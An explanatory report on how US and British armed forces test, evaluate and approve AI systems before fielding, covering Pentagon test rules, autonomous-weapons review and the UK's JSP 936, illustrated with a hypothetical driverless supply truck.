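# How armed forces test and approve AI systems before fielding, and how they check for bias afterwards

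## What is being tested, and what do the terms mean?

Armed forces test AI systems before fielding them, which means issuing them to units for real use. As with a radar or a rifle, the aim is to learn whether the system works, where it stops working and how it fails, before anyone depends on it. An official approves each system for a stated use. American rules also call for further testing once the system is in service.

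Military AI software varies widely. The Pentagon's Maven project, which began in 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes a broader product, the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built to help commanders follow a battle and combine intelligence. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. These uses include automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, software that carries out a task of several steps by itself. Autonomous vehicles choose their own course. Pentagon staff also use AI tools to write the reports that the department owes Congress (Fortune, 2026). Many such office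 tools run on a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, which does many tasks and was not built for one military use.

The amount of testing should depend on how much harm an error can do. A clumsy sentence in a draft report does little damage, but a wrong label on an object in an image can feed into a decision about what to attack. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, uses the labelling example to show how an ordinary error becomes a grave one. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes risk as a combination of the likelihood of a failure and its consequences, with exposure growing with the number of systems in use and the hours they run. An airliner needs a great deal of evidence on both counts,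 while a handful of machines in brief use may need less. By the same reasoning, a chatbot on every desk is not automatically a minor risk, since small errors add up.

### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

Test, evaluation, verification and validation are often grouped as TEVV, and people use the terms loosely. Dstl defines a test as a check of one specific function against a pass or fail mark, and an evaluation as an overall judgement based on many tests and experimental use. Verification checks the system against its written specification, while validation checks it against what the user needs. Assurance is the broader process of organising all this evidence into an argument that a decision-maker can follow, and the written argument is called an assurance case or safety case. Dstl wants the evidence to include failures, because assessors who have found none probably have not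 looked hard enough.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose an army wants software that predicts gearbox failures in its helicopters, so that a spare is ready when a gearbox wears out. The contract requires a warning at least ten flying hours ahead for nine in ten of the gearboxes that will fail, and allows false alarms on no more than one in twenty of the sound ones. The developer runs the software on old maintenance records, and it meets both requirements. When a squadron tries it, the warnings are correct and let crews ground the aircraft in time, but the spares arrive too late. A new gearbox takes three weeks to arrive, and a busy helicopter flies ten hours in a few days. Verification could not have found this fault, because it checks the software against the specification, and the specification was wrong.

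A "validation dataset" is data that the developer uses during training to adjust the model's settings. A model can do very well on it before anyone has used the system, so a good result is not validation in this sense.

### Counting the errors

Nearly all testing of AI that detects or classifies things uses figures like those in the contract. Suppose the old records cover 1,000 gearboxes, 40 of which later failed.

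| | Gearbox later failed | Gearbox stayed sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| No alarm | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the software found (36 of 40, or 90 per cent). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound gearboxes that it wrongly flagged (48 of 960, or 5 per cent). Precision is the share of alarms that were right (36 of 84, or about 43 per cent). So a mechanic who strips down a gearbox after an alarm will more often than not find nothing wrong, even though the software meets the contract's requirements.

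Accuracy is the share of all answers that were correct. It is the measure outsiders know best and often the least useful. Here it is 94.8 per cent, while a program that never raised an alarm would score 96 per cent.

Precision also depends on how common the real cases are. If only 4 gearboxes in 1,000 fail in a newer fleet, and recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision drops to about 7 per cent. A precision figure from one setting therefore does not apply to another where targets are rarer. Which error matters more depends on the task. Missing a failing gearbox may bring down a helicopter, while a false alarm wastes a day's work. In target recognition, a false alarm can mean mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target.

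### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces divide testing into two kinds. Developmental testing takes place while engineers design and build the system, to find faults and show that it meets its requirements. Operational testing comes closer to real use. US law defines it as a field test under realistic conditions, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat when used by "typical military users". The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, matches developmental testing to verification and operational testing to validation. This is a good first approximation, but in practice the two kinds of testing overlap, and Pentagon programmes are instructed to combine them where they can.

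In the traditional sequence for aircraft, as the National Academies describe it, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing, where engineers re-examine its specifications. After it passes both, the service can field it. In the gearbox case, the developmental test would have been the run on old records, and the operational test the squadron's trial, which revealed the three-week wait.

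Requirements can also become outdated. Officials set them early in a programme, using their best guess about the enemy and the operating environment, and the final operational test may come years later. The Defense Science Board points out that conditions have often changed by then, so that a system built exactly to its requirements faces a threat they don't cover.

Operational testing is independent of the developer because the developer wants the system to pass, and so does the office buying it, which has a budget and a schedule to keep. With learned software, a developer who has seen the test data can also tune the model to them, deliberately or not, and the score then measures little beyond how well the model handles those examples. Testers therefore use an independent test set, which they withhold from the developer and which never enters training or tuning. The testers' own independence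 has limits. In the United States, each military service runs its own operational test agency, so the testers are separate from the programme office but still belong to the service that wants the equipment.

### Why learned software is hard to test

In ordinary software, programmers write the decision rules. A coded gearbox monitor might contain a line that raises an alarm when vibration passes a certain level. A tester can read that line, ask where the level came from, and try values just above and below it. A machine-learning model has no such line. During training, a program works through many past examples and adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the outputs come close to the known answers. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US manual on operational testing of AI, the basic difference from conventional systems is that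 the logic comes from patterns in the training data. The data therefore serve partly as a specification, as Dstl observes. A folder of pictures labelled "truck" determines what the model will treat as a truck, and the specification lacks anything the folder leaves out.

This undermines conventional verification, in which engineers normally split a broad requirement into narrower ones until each is small enough to check against a particular piece of the design. Success in the small checks then supports confidence in the whole. With AI, Dstl explains, the broad requirement is often vague because the system has to cope with uncertain surroundings, and the requirement has only an indirect influence on the details of the finished software. For example, nobody can identify the weights that implement the instruction "recognise a truck under camouflage netting".

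Retraining on the same data can produce a different model, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to plan for this. The two models may have the same overall score but fail on different pictures, so a test result applies only to the model that was tested. Changing the hardware can also change a model's answers, because the computer aboard a vehicle is often smaller than the one used for training and may store numbers less precisely. Dstl advises testing again after any change to data, algorithm or hardware. This includes regression testing, which repeats earlier tests on a new version to see whether anything got worse.

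No test programme can cover more than a tiny fraction of the inputs an AI system could receive. Even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take about 10 to the power 2,466 forms. Ordinary software and aircraft also have too many possible inputs to test them all. But according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's developmental test office, machine learning differs because it has no comparable theory of how performance varies with conditions. With such a theory, engineers can test at a few points and work out what happens in between. An aircraft that flies well at two speeds will, within known limits, fly well at the speeds between them. In machine learning, a small change in the input can change the output sharply. Testers still set an operating envelope, the stated conditions in which a system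 is meant to work, but good results at several points inside it are weaker evidence about the rest than they would be for an aircraft.

After a model is fielded, the data it receives can change, and so can the relationship between those data and the right answer. Both are forms of drift, which can make the model perform worse even if nobody has changed it.

The National Academies and the Defense Science Board disagree about how badly all this damages the established methods. The National Academies say that processes with a clear line between developmental and operational testing fail when applied to AI, whatever the system. The Defense Science Board thinks the difficulty depends on the system. It judges present methods generally adequate for software that recognises major combat vehicles, because the vehicles and sensors change slowly and success is easy to measure. Systems against roadside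 bombs are harder to test, because bomb-makers adapt and an update may have to go out within days or hours, which leaves time only for automated tests with a person reviewing the results. Electronic warfare equipment that adapts in real time is the hardest, because it changes too fast for any person to check. For this equipment, the board would have engineers build in limits on inputs and outputs and test those limits beforehand. The board's view seems more useful because it ties the difficulty to the speed of change. Its judgement about vehicle recognition holds only while the vehicles, their camouflage and the sensors stay much the same.

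### Who decides and who advises

The developer, usually a company, trains the model and holds most of the knowledge about it. Some of that knowledge goes into two short documents. A data card describes where a dataset came from, and a model card describes what the model is for, how it scored and where it fails. The programme manager is the government official who runs the purchase. Under the Department of Defense manual, the manager must also get testers access to the training data and write the plan for looking after the system once it is in service.

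Test centres in each service work with the programme on developmental testing, and the service's operational test agency runs the independent trials. At the Pentagon level, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the Secretary of Defense and publishes an annual report on operational testing. It has power over how testing happens because programmes on an oversight list must submit their operational test documents to it for review. According to the Defense Science Board, about 270 programmes were under Pentagon-level test oversight in 2023.

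A different official, the approving authority, decides whether to buy the system. In American usage this is the milestone decision authority, a senior acquisition official who weighs the test results alongside cost, schedule and military need. The testers provide evidence for the decision but cannot veto it. By approving a system, the official accepts its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place and working. A separate permission, the authority to operate, lets software run on a government network. It is based on cybersecurity risk, so a model can have one and still be poor at its job. Finally, the commander who receives the system decides whether to rely on it in a particular mission.

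### How the arrangements arose

The Pentagon formalised its oversight of testing around 1972, under the officials who also ran defence research. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to give the Secretary of Defense a judgement from outside the organisation buying the equipment. Around 1995 the office also took on live-fire testing, which examines whether equipment survives attack and whether weapons do the intended damage. These arrangements developed around aircraft, vehicles and missiles, and AI was added late. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Science Board interprets each as a requirement for testers. For example, it takes "equitable" to require techniques for discovering unintended bias, and "governable" to require proof that people can shut the system off.

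Two recent name changes can make these documents confusing. In 2025 President Trump renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War by executive order, though a formal change needs an act of Congress. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that on 29 September 2026 he signed another order, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. As a result, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI, became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) dates the announcement to 13 November. Existing regulations on AI stayed in force, as Vincent notes, and most of the rules and studies on testing still use the older names.

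## What must an AI system pass before US forces field it?

Suppose the US Army wants a driverless truck to carry ammunition and water to forward units. One AI model uses camera images to find the track and spot people in the way, and a second plans the route. Under Pentagon rules, a large programme of this kind would go through five stages before full production. Most of the sequence comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing of all military equipment.

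| Stage | Main document | Who approves or signs | What can stop the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Test and evaluation master plan, or test strategy | The Army, plus Pentagon-level test officials if they oversee the programme | No operational test can start without an approved strategy |
| Developmental testing | Test data and reports | The programme's testers | Serious faults send it back to the engineers |
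| Readiness review | Certificate of readiness for operational testing | The Army, under its own review process | Unfixed faults, missing safety certificates or unmet entry conditions |
| Operational and live-fire testing | A plan and a report for each test | The Army's testers write the plan, and DOT&E approves it if it oversees the programme | DOT&E rejects the plan, or required data are missing |
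| Decision | Test agency's report and DOT&E's own report | The milestone decision authority | The authority refuses or postpones production |

On 9 December 2024, the day the instruction took effect, the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, which adds requirements for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. (The instruction refers to an AI manual numbered 5000.97, apparently an earlier number for the same document.) According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, programmes must follow instructions and manuals, while guidebooks advise practitioners on how to do the work.

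Developmental testing of AI has guidebooks but seems to have no binding manual of its own. The Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) records that Instruction 5000.98 replaced all earlier policy on operational and live-fire testing. Developmental testing stayed under an older instruction, 5000.89, and CSIAC's slides list its replacement as a future document. Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since issued a manual on the cybersecurity part of developmental testing.

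### The test strategy

The programme manager first sets up a test team that includes the Army's operational testers, future users, intelligence staff, safety officers and specialists in AI and statistics. Before writing a strategy, the team checks that the requirements are measurable and achievable. For example, "The truck shall avoid people reliably" is too vague to measure. A better requirement would be that the truck stops short of a standing adult in 99 of 100 runs at 36 kilometres an hour, by day, on dry gravel.

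The team then writes the master plan. For a major programme, the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* lists the minimum contents, including objectives and measures for each kind of testing, a schedule, entry and exit conditions for each phase, and the source of funding. The plan also has a "decision support key", which matches each upcoming decision with the test data officials will need to make it. A separate manual from the Department of Defense (2024) explains how to write the operational and live-fire parts.

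For an AI system, the plan must also meet Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense applies to AI on every acquisition pathway, including secret programmes and missile defence. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If the truck's developer trained the route planner by rewarding it for successful trips in a simulator, the manual would not cover the planner, although Instruction 5000.98 would still cover the whole truck.

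The manual lists what the strategy must contain. For the truck, the main items might look like this:

| Required item | What the Army's strategy might contain |
|---|---|
| Data cards | Where the driving footage came from, who labelled it, and which roads and seasons it covers |
| Model cards | Each model's scores by day, at night and in rain, and its known failures |
| Process for test data | Who collects footage that the developer will never see, and how the collection will grow |
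| Metrics | Recall and precision in spotting people, plus mission measures such as loads delivered on time |
| Simulation plan | Which rare or dangerous events to simulate, and how to check the simulator against real driving |
| Human-machine teaming strategy | How to judge whether soldiers can supervise the truck and take over from it |
| Ethical principles | Evidence that the truck meets each of the five principles in its actual mission |
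| Safety strategy | How to examine the functions in which an AI error could injure someone |
| Monitoring plan | Which changes, such as a new camera or new terrain, would call for more testing |

The truck has two models, so the strategy must cover each of them and their combined results. The camera model might occasionally mistake a shadow for a ditch, which does no harm by itself. But the planner might then steer around the "ditch" into soft ground, where the truck gets stuck. Separate tests of the two models could easily miss this.

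The team decides how much testing to do by estimating which failures would most damage the mission, and it concentrates the trials on those. If it misjudges the risks early on, it can leave a gap in all the later testing.

### Getting access to the model

Testers can do little of this without the developer's cooperation. A model card that the company filled in by itself still needs to be checked. Under the manual, testers therefore work with the programme manager on the contract to obtain access to the developer's computing environment, the training and validation data, the model's architecture and weights, and the training settings. This access should be detailed enough for them to evaluate the developer's own results.

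These rules bind the Pentagon's offices and apply to the company only through its contract. If the Army signs without the necessary terms, its testers must still examine the model but cannot make the company hand it over. The Army can best secure access before it chooses a supplier, while companies are still competing, often before anyone has written a detailed test plan.

The programme manager also appoints a "trusted agent", who helps the testers choose and maintain the independent test set.

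### Testing the model, the truck and the crew

Guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides AI testing into four categories. Model testing examines the trained model alone. Systems integration testing examines the model after engineers have connected it to the sensors, computers and other software. Human-systems integration testing examines how people and the system work together. The fourth category is operational testing. The categories can overlap in time, and a programme may have to retrain a model because of a fault elsewhere in the system, such as in a truck's brakes or screens.

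Much of the work in the first three categories happens during developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers AI-enabled systems in general. In September, the Department of Defense (2025) completed a second guidebook that covers autonomous systems and goes through the policies that apply to them, including the directive on autonomous weapons. The truck would come under both guidebooks because it contains AI models and drives itself.

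Model testing for the truck means running recorded footage through the camera model and counting the people it finds and misses. Manual 5000.101 requires some testing of the model alone but only lists what that testing "may include". The list includes tests for bias, security and instability, including when an adversary is trying to deceive the model. It also suggests linking each of the model's capabilities to a requirement for the whole system, so that a better score has a known military use.

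The manual also lets developers repeat training and checking until the model reaches the required scores. This is normal engineering, but a model may pass partly by luck with enough attempts at the same test. The independent test set guards against that, unless testers also use it repeatedly.

The manual is stricter about the complete system, and lists what testing "must include". Testers have to run the model on the hardware and software that the Army plans to use, and consider what happens when engineers compress it to fit a smaller computer. The camera model could have the same recall on an office computer and on the truck's own computer, but take a tenth of a second to process an image on the first and half a second on the second. At 36 kilometres an hour, the truck would travel five metres instead of one before it could begin to brake.

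Testers must also examine the consequences of errors and any unexpected behaviour from interactions between the parts. The distinction between "may" and "must" seems partly justified, because the Army will field the truck, and a good model score means little if the truck reacts too late. But model tests are cheap and quick, and they often show why a truck failed when a field trial shows only that it did. A programme that did only the minimum testing on the model would probably have avoidable problems later.

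The third category concerns the soldiers. Under the manual, testers evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They also examine displays, instructions and workload. A soldier may easily supervise one truck but lose track when watching six, which could make the convoy less safe even if each truck behaves exactly as it did in earlier tests.

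CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned in a report on testing AI and autonomy that good technical scores may not translate into good results in the field. It recommended revising the metrics as testing goes on. It also argued that the Pentagon should adapt its safety rules for tests, because failures in uncrewed and crewed vehicles pose different risks to human life. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the truck, which has nobody aboard to injure, but less so when soldiers are walking beside it.

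### Operational testing

Before an operational test, officials hold a readiness review of the earlier results, the safety certificates, the remaining technical risks and the entry conditions in the master plan. The instruction also requires the programme manager to leave enough time and money to correct faults before the next phase.

Instruction 5000.98 distinguishes five types of operational test. An early operational assessment may consist largely of studying designs, simulations and early test data. An operational assessment tests a pre-production version and gives a preliminary judgement. The initial operational test is the main trial, with trained users and equipment like that the factory will produce. Follow-on tests examine later changes, new missions or worse performance in service. Operational demonstrations belong to a faster acquisition pathway.

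For the truck, the initial operational test might have a supply company run convoys for several weeks, at night and in rain, while another unit jams its communications and lays obstacles. The test covers the whole mission, so the soldiers also load the trucks, plan the routes, and recover and repair any trucks that get stuck. The manufacturer's engineers can take part only in the roles they will have when the truck is in service. Otherwise, they could keep a poor system running throughout the trial without the testers noticing.

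If the programme is on DOT&E's oversight list, the Army must submit its test plan at least 30 days before the test, unless the parties agree on another timetable. No operational or live-fire test can begin until DOT&E approves the plan, the strategy and the resources. DOT&E must also agree to later changes, although a test leader who cannot reach its representatives in time may make a change and inform them afterwards. If the testers lose or fail to collect required data, the test remains incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement.

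A programme goes on DOT&E's oversight list because of its cost, because Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical combat capability. A modest AI purchase may meet none of these conditions. It must still undergo operational testing, but DOT&E doesn't approve the test plan or write an independent report.

The testers judge four qualities. Effectiveness is whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system. Suitability includes reliability, maintenance and ease of use. Survivability is the system's ability to withstand attack, and lethality is its ability to damage a target. For AI, Manual 5000.101 adds an evaluation against the Pentagon's five ethical principles, which is meant to inform the testers' judgement of effectiveness and suitability.

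Some of the principles are much easier to test than others. To test "governable", a soldier can order the truck to stop while testers measure how long it takes. "Reliable" requires testing within defined uses, which the programme has to do anyway. "Responsible" and "traceable" mostly concern people's conduct and understanding, so testers would learn more from interviews and records than from driving trials. For "equitable", the department has two standards. In its 2020 principles, it commits to deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, while the manual's glossary defines equitable AI as fair and operating in an unbiased manner. A programme that took every reasonable step but still produced a biased model would meet the first standard and fail the second. The manual itself sets no pass mark and refers programmes to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit for specifics.

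### Live-fire and adversarial testing

Under Instruction 5000.98, live-fire testing covers cyber and electronic attacks as well as bullets and explosives. Testing begins with components, while engineers can still change the design cheaply, and normally ends with an attack on a complete vehicle loaded for combat. The Secretary of Defense can waive that last test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but DOT&E must first certify that the alternative tests are adequate, and the Secretary must tell Congress.

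Manual 5000.101 also requires testers to consider attacks on the AI's data, model and sensors. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data used to build or check a model. For example, someone might add pictures to the truck's training set to teach it to ignore people in a certain uniform. Evasion means deceiving the finished model, for example with a painted sheet that makes an open road look blocked. Interrogation means questioning a system to obtain information from it. Extraction, in ordinary security usage, means copying a model or its training data through repeated queries.

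Passing these tests gives weaker assurance than passing an armour test, because attackers can invent a new pattern for the painted sheet in an afternoon. A steel plate that stops a given round will stop an identical round next year, but a system that withstood the patterns testers tried may fail against the next one.

### The decision

The Army's test agency and DOT&E analyse the data independently. For a programme on its list, DOT&E sends its own report to the Secretary's office, the milestone decision authority, the Joint Staff, the military services and the defence committees of Congress. The milestone decision authority can overrule a critical report but can't easily keep it from Congress.

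US law also bars a major programme from going beyond a limited first production run until it has completed the initial operational test and the committees have received DOT&E's report. The law doesn't require a good result, so a truck that broke down every day could still go into full production if the authority accepted the risk. Some trucks may reach units earlier, because an operational assessment can support a decision to field a limited version.

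If the truck exchanges data with other services, it needs an interoperability certificate from the Joint Interoperability Test Command before the Army can field it. The software also needs an authority to operate.

In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how such purchases are managed by creating a "direct reporting" portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). The testing instruction and the AI manual apply to every part of the department, so they would cover a truck that the manager's office bought.

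### Faster routes

The steps described so far apply to major capability acquisition, the Pentagon's pathway for large equipment programmes. Its other pathways have different operational testing requirements.

| Pathway | Typical purchase | Main operational test | Follow-on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Large equipment programme | Initial operational test before full-rate production | Yes |
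| Software | Software with frequent releases | Initial operational test for fielding and full deployment | Yes |
| Middle tier | Rapid prototype or rapid fielding of fairly mature equipment | Operational demonstration | Generally no |
| Urgent capability | Equipment for a pressing need in current operations | Operational assessment can support early fielding | Generally no |

The software pathway requires more testing than its reputation for speed suggests. As on a major programme, an operational assessment cannot replace the initial operational test. The pathway saves time more by splitting the work into small pieces, automating tests and having testers keep pace with releases than by cutting tests. If the Army bought only the route-planning software, for trucks it already owned, this pathway might suit the purchase well.

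The larger reduction comes on the other two pathways. In the middle tier, a demonstration can give a preliminary judgement if the programme plans to move the system to another pathway for more testing. If the system is going straight into service, testers must run the demonstration as though it were an initial operational test.

Suppose a brigade in a desert uses the urgent pathway to request twenty trucks within months. Testers could run a short assessment on desert roads with that brigade's drivers, and officials could field the trucks based on the results. The assessment applies only to that theatre and that use. It would provide almost no evidence about snow, so if the Army later moved the trucks to Norway, neither the commander there nor the manufacturer would have evidence that the camera model could find a track under ice. The AI manual still applies, but its model cards and monitoring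 plan may be the new unit's only warning.

Less testing can be the right choice when the need is urgent. If soldiers are dying in supply convoys, a mediocre driverless truck may save lives before a better-tested one is ready. But equipment bought for an emergency tends to stay in service afterwards.

### Extra review for autonomous weapons

Arming the truck could bring in another set of officials. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Everything depends on what the gun is for:

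- If a soldier chooses each target and the gun merely tracks it and times the shot, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review.
- If the gun selects and shoots incoming drones by itself to protect the truck, while a soldier watches and can stop it, the weapon is autonomous but also exempt. The directive makes an exception for supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles against equipment.
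- If the gun can select and shoot people, the exception no longer applies, even with a soldier watching. The truck needs both approvals.

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. All three officials in each review must approve. Without all three approvals, the directive's flow chart ends at "Do not develop or field the system."

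The first review covers designs and plans. The officials verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not require a person to approve every shot. They check that the weapon will stay within the time, place and other limits its commander intends, and that it will stop or request the operator's input if it cannot. The design must account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The project must also have a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

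Before fielding, the three officials look for proof that the weapon has been tested in realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that the tests showed engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training and clear controls for switching functions on and off. A monitoring regime must be in place, and lawyers must have completed their review. The directive sets no numerical limit on errors. Programmes should minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so the officials have to decide what is acceptable.

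Under the directive, fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however it was acquired, so a service can't avoid the review by calling its weapon a prototype. Genuine tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, in which three senior officials have to look at the test results. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole, which seems fair as far as the review goes, since the directive doesn't define urgency. But the waiver doesn't affect a separate section of the directive, which requires rigorous developmental and operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

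Outsiders know very little about how often the review happens. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Human Rights Watch. Four years later the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Several weapons may have gone through the review, or none.

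### Changes ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is still the best guide to the procedure. Manual 5000.101 also appears unchanged since it was issued in December 2024.

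The memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, asked the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the department to warn against any revision that shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. Whether faster deployment conflicts with those safeguards depends on which barriers officials remove. Dropping a duplicate form would not reduce safety. But without the pre-development review, a programme could spend years on a design before senior officials asked how a soldier could stop the system.

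The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would instruct the Pentagon to update the same directive, and a Senate draft has more detailed provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Final passage of the Senate provisions was uncertain.

Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. It applies to weapon systems and exempts autonomous software that is not part of one. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update. The choice would affect a program that picks targets for many separate guns and drones. Under the present definitions,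 officials could review each weapon separately, or find each one exempt because an operator has approved the target, without a senior review of the software that proposed it.

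## How do Britain and other countries approve military AI?

If the British Army wanted the same driverless supply truck, the main AI rules would be in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). JSPs apply across the ministry and the armed forces. The project team would estimate how much harm the truck could do, and that estimate would determine how senior an official must approve it.

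JSP 936 covers more kinds of AI than the American manual, which leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning. The British policy's examples include language models for personnel work and reinforcement learning in command systems, so it would cover the truck's route planner even if the developer had trained it by trial and error. It does not cover search engines or predictive text, nor does it cover office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk.

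The policy applies from the moment someone first considers using AI until the equipment leaves service. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice. A team that can't meet a requirement may tailor it, but must then assess and manage the extra risk.

### From first idea to risk rating

The team has to weigh AI against the technology the Army already has. If the AI carries a major risk or worse, the team should record its reasons for choosing it and have a suitably senior official agree to them. The team must also take legal advice at the start. It then identifies everyone the truck might affect, including soldiers in the convoy, mechanics and civilians on the road, and considers the effects on each group. If the truck can drive itself and also be driven remotely, the team must repeat this analysis for each mode.

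The ethical risk assessment is organised around five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022:

- Human-centricity: the team weighs the good and bad effects on people.
- Responsibility: named humans answer for what the system does.
- Understanding: the people involved know enough about its behaviour to do their jobs.
- Bias and harm mitigation: the team looks for unintended biases and harms and reduces them.
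- Reliability: the system works as intended, copes with unexpected inputs and resists attack.

Ethical risks under this policy can include engineering faults, such as a camera that misses people at dusk.

Each use of AI then gets a rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who approves it:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
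| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the ministry's joint committees on requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The "top-level budget" organisation, such as the Army, which can delegate to its normal business processes |

This scale is separate from the ministry's cost thresholds, so cheap software could go to ministers if its ethical risk were high enough. In the United States, DOT&E may never put a small AI purchase on its oversight list.

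The rating uses residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the planned safeguards. A heavy truck that drives itself among soldiers is dangerous, but the Army might limit it to walking pace near people, fit an emergency stop on each side and keep civilians off the route. The team might then rate the risk as moderate, and the Army itself could approve the truck.

Rating the residual risk makes sense, because ministers would have too much to review if they had to examine every dangerous system with good safeguards. But the team makes its first assessment before it has built or tested those safeguards. If it is too optimistic about an emergency stop, for example, it will rate the risk too low and a less senior person will check its work. JSP 936 partly guards against this. Senior leaders must keep evidence for their risk decisions, with advice from qualified staff, and teams must reassess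 when material changes to a project alter its risks. The policy also recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects.

The public can look up who approves a severe risk, but can't check what makes a risk severe or how teams apply the scale. The published part of JSP 936 leaves the detailed assessment framework to a second part, which contains guidance. *Supporting Resources*, an undated page from a set of AI ethics materials developed with Dstl, lists the risk assessment toolkit in that second part as unavailable to the general public, though this may change.

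The published part requires officials who run "medium or high risk" projects to inform their organisation's senior officer for responsible AI, but the scale has no rating called medium or high. The phrase presumably means moderate and above.

### Weapons and contentious uses

British policy gives "special attention" to AI in kinetic effects (the use of physical force) and in novel or contentious applications. If the Army put a gun on the truck and let AI aim it, the project would fall under kinetic effects. Software that read soldiers' messages to predict who might desert would probably count as contentious.

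The project must refer such a case to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, when the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. It must also notify the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance. Read literally, the condition about risk means that being a weapon isn't enough on its own to send an AI system to ministers. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's report on the policy's first year, is similarly loose and says that novel, higher-risk or contentious applications "may" need approval at very senior levels.

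The American directive on autonomous weapons sorts weapons by what they do. It would exempt a gun that only shot down drones, and automatically send one that selected human targets to particular officials. Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes no list of acceptable or forbidden systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does its task. Under its JSP 936, the review of either gun would depend on the gun's rating. This could lead to closer review of a dangerous weapon that fits an American exemption, but programme managers and Parliament would find it harder to predict who will review a weapon.

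The ministry wants "meaningful human control" over all these systems, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording doesn't settle whether a person must approve each shot, and neither does the American phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement.

### The evidence behind an approval

JSP 936 requires the team to set performance targets for the truck's operating envelope and show that the truck meets them, with more confidence where a failure would do more harm. Verification and validation must cover the whole envelope, including its edges and realistic rare cases. The team must also show that the truck behaves safely when it encounters something outside the envelope, such as a flooded road.

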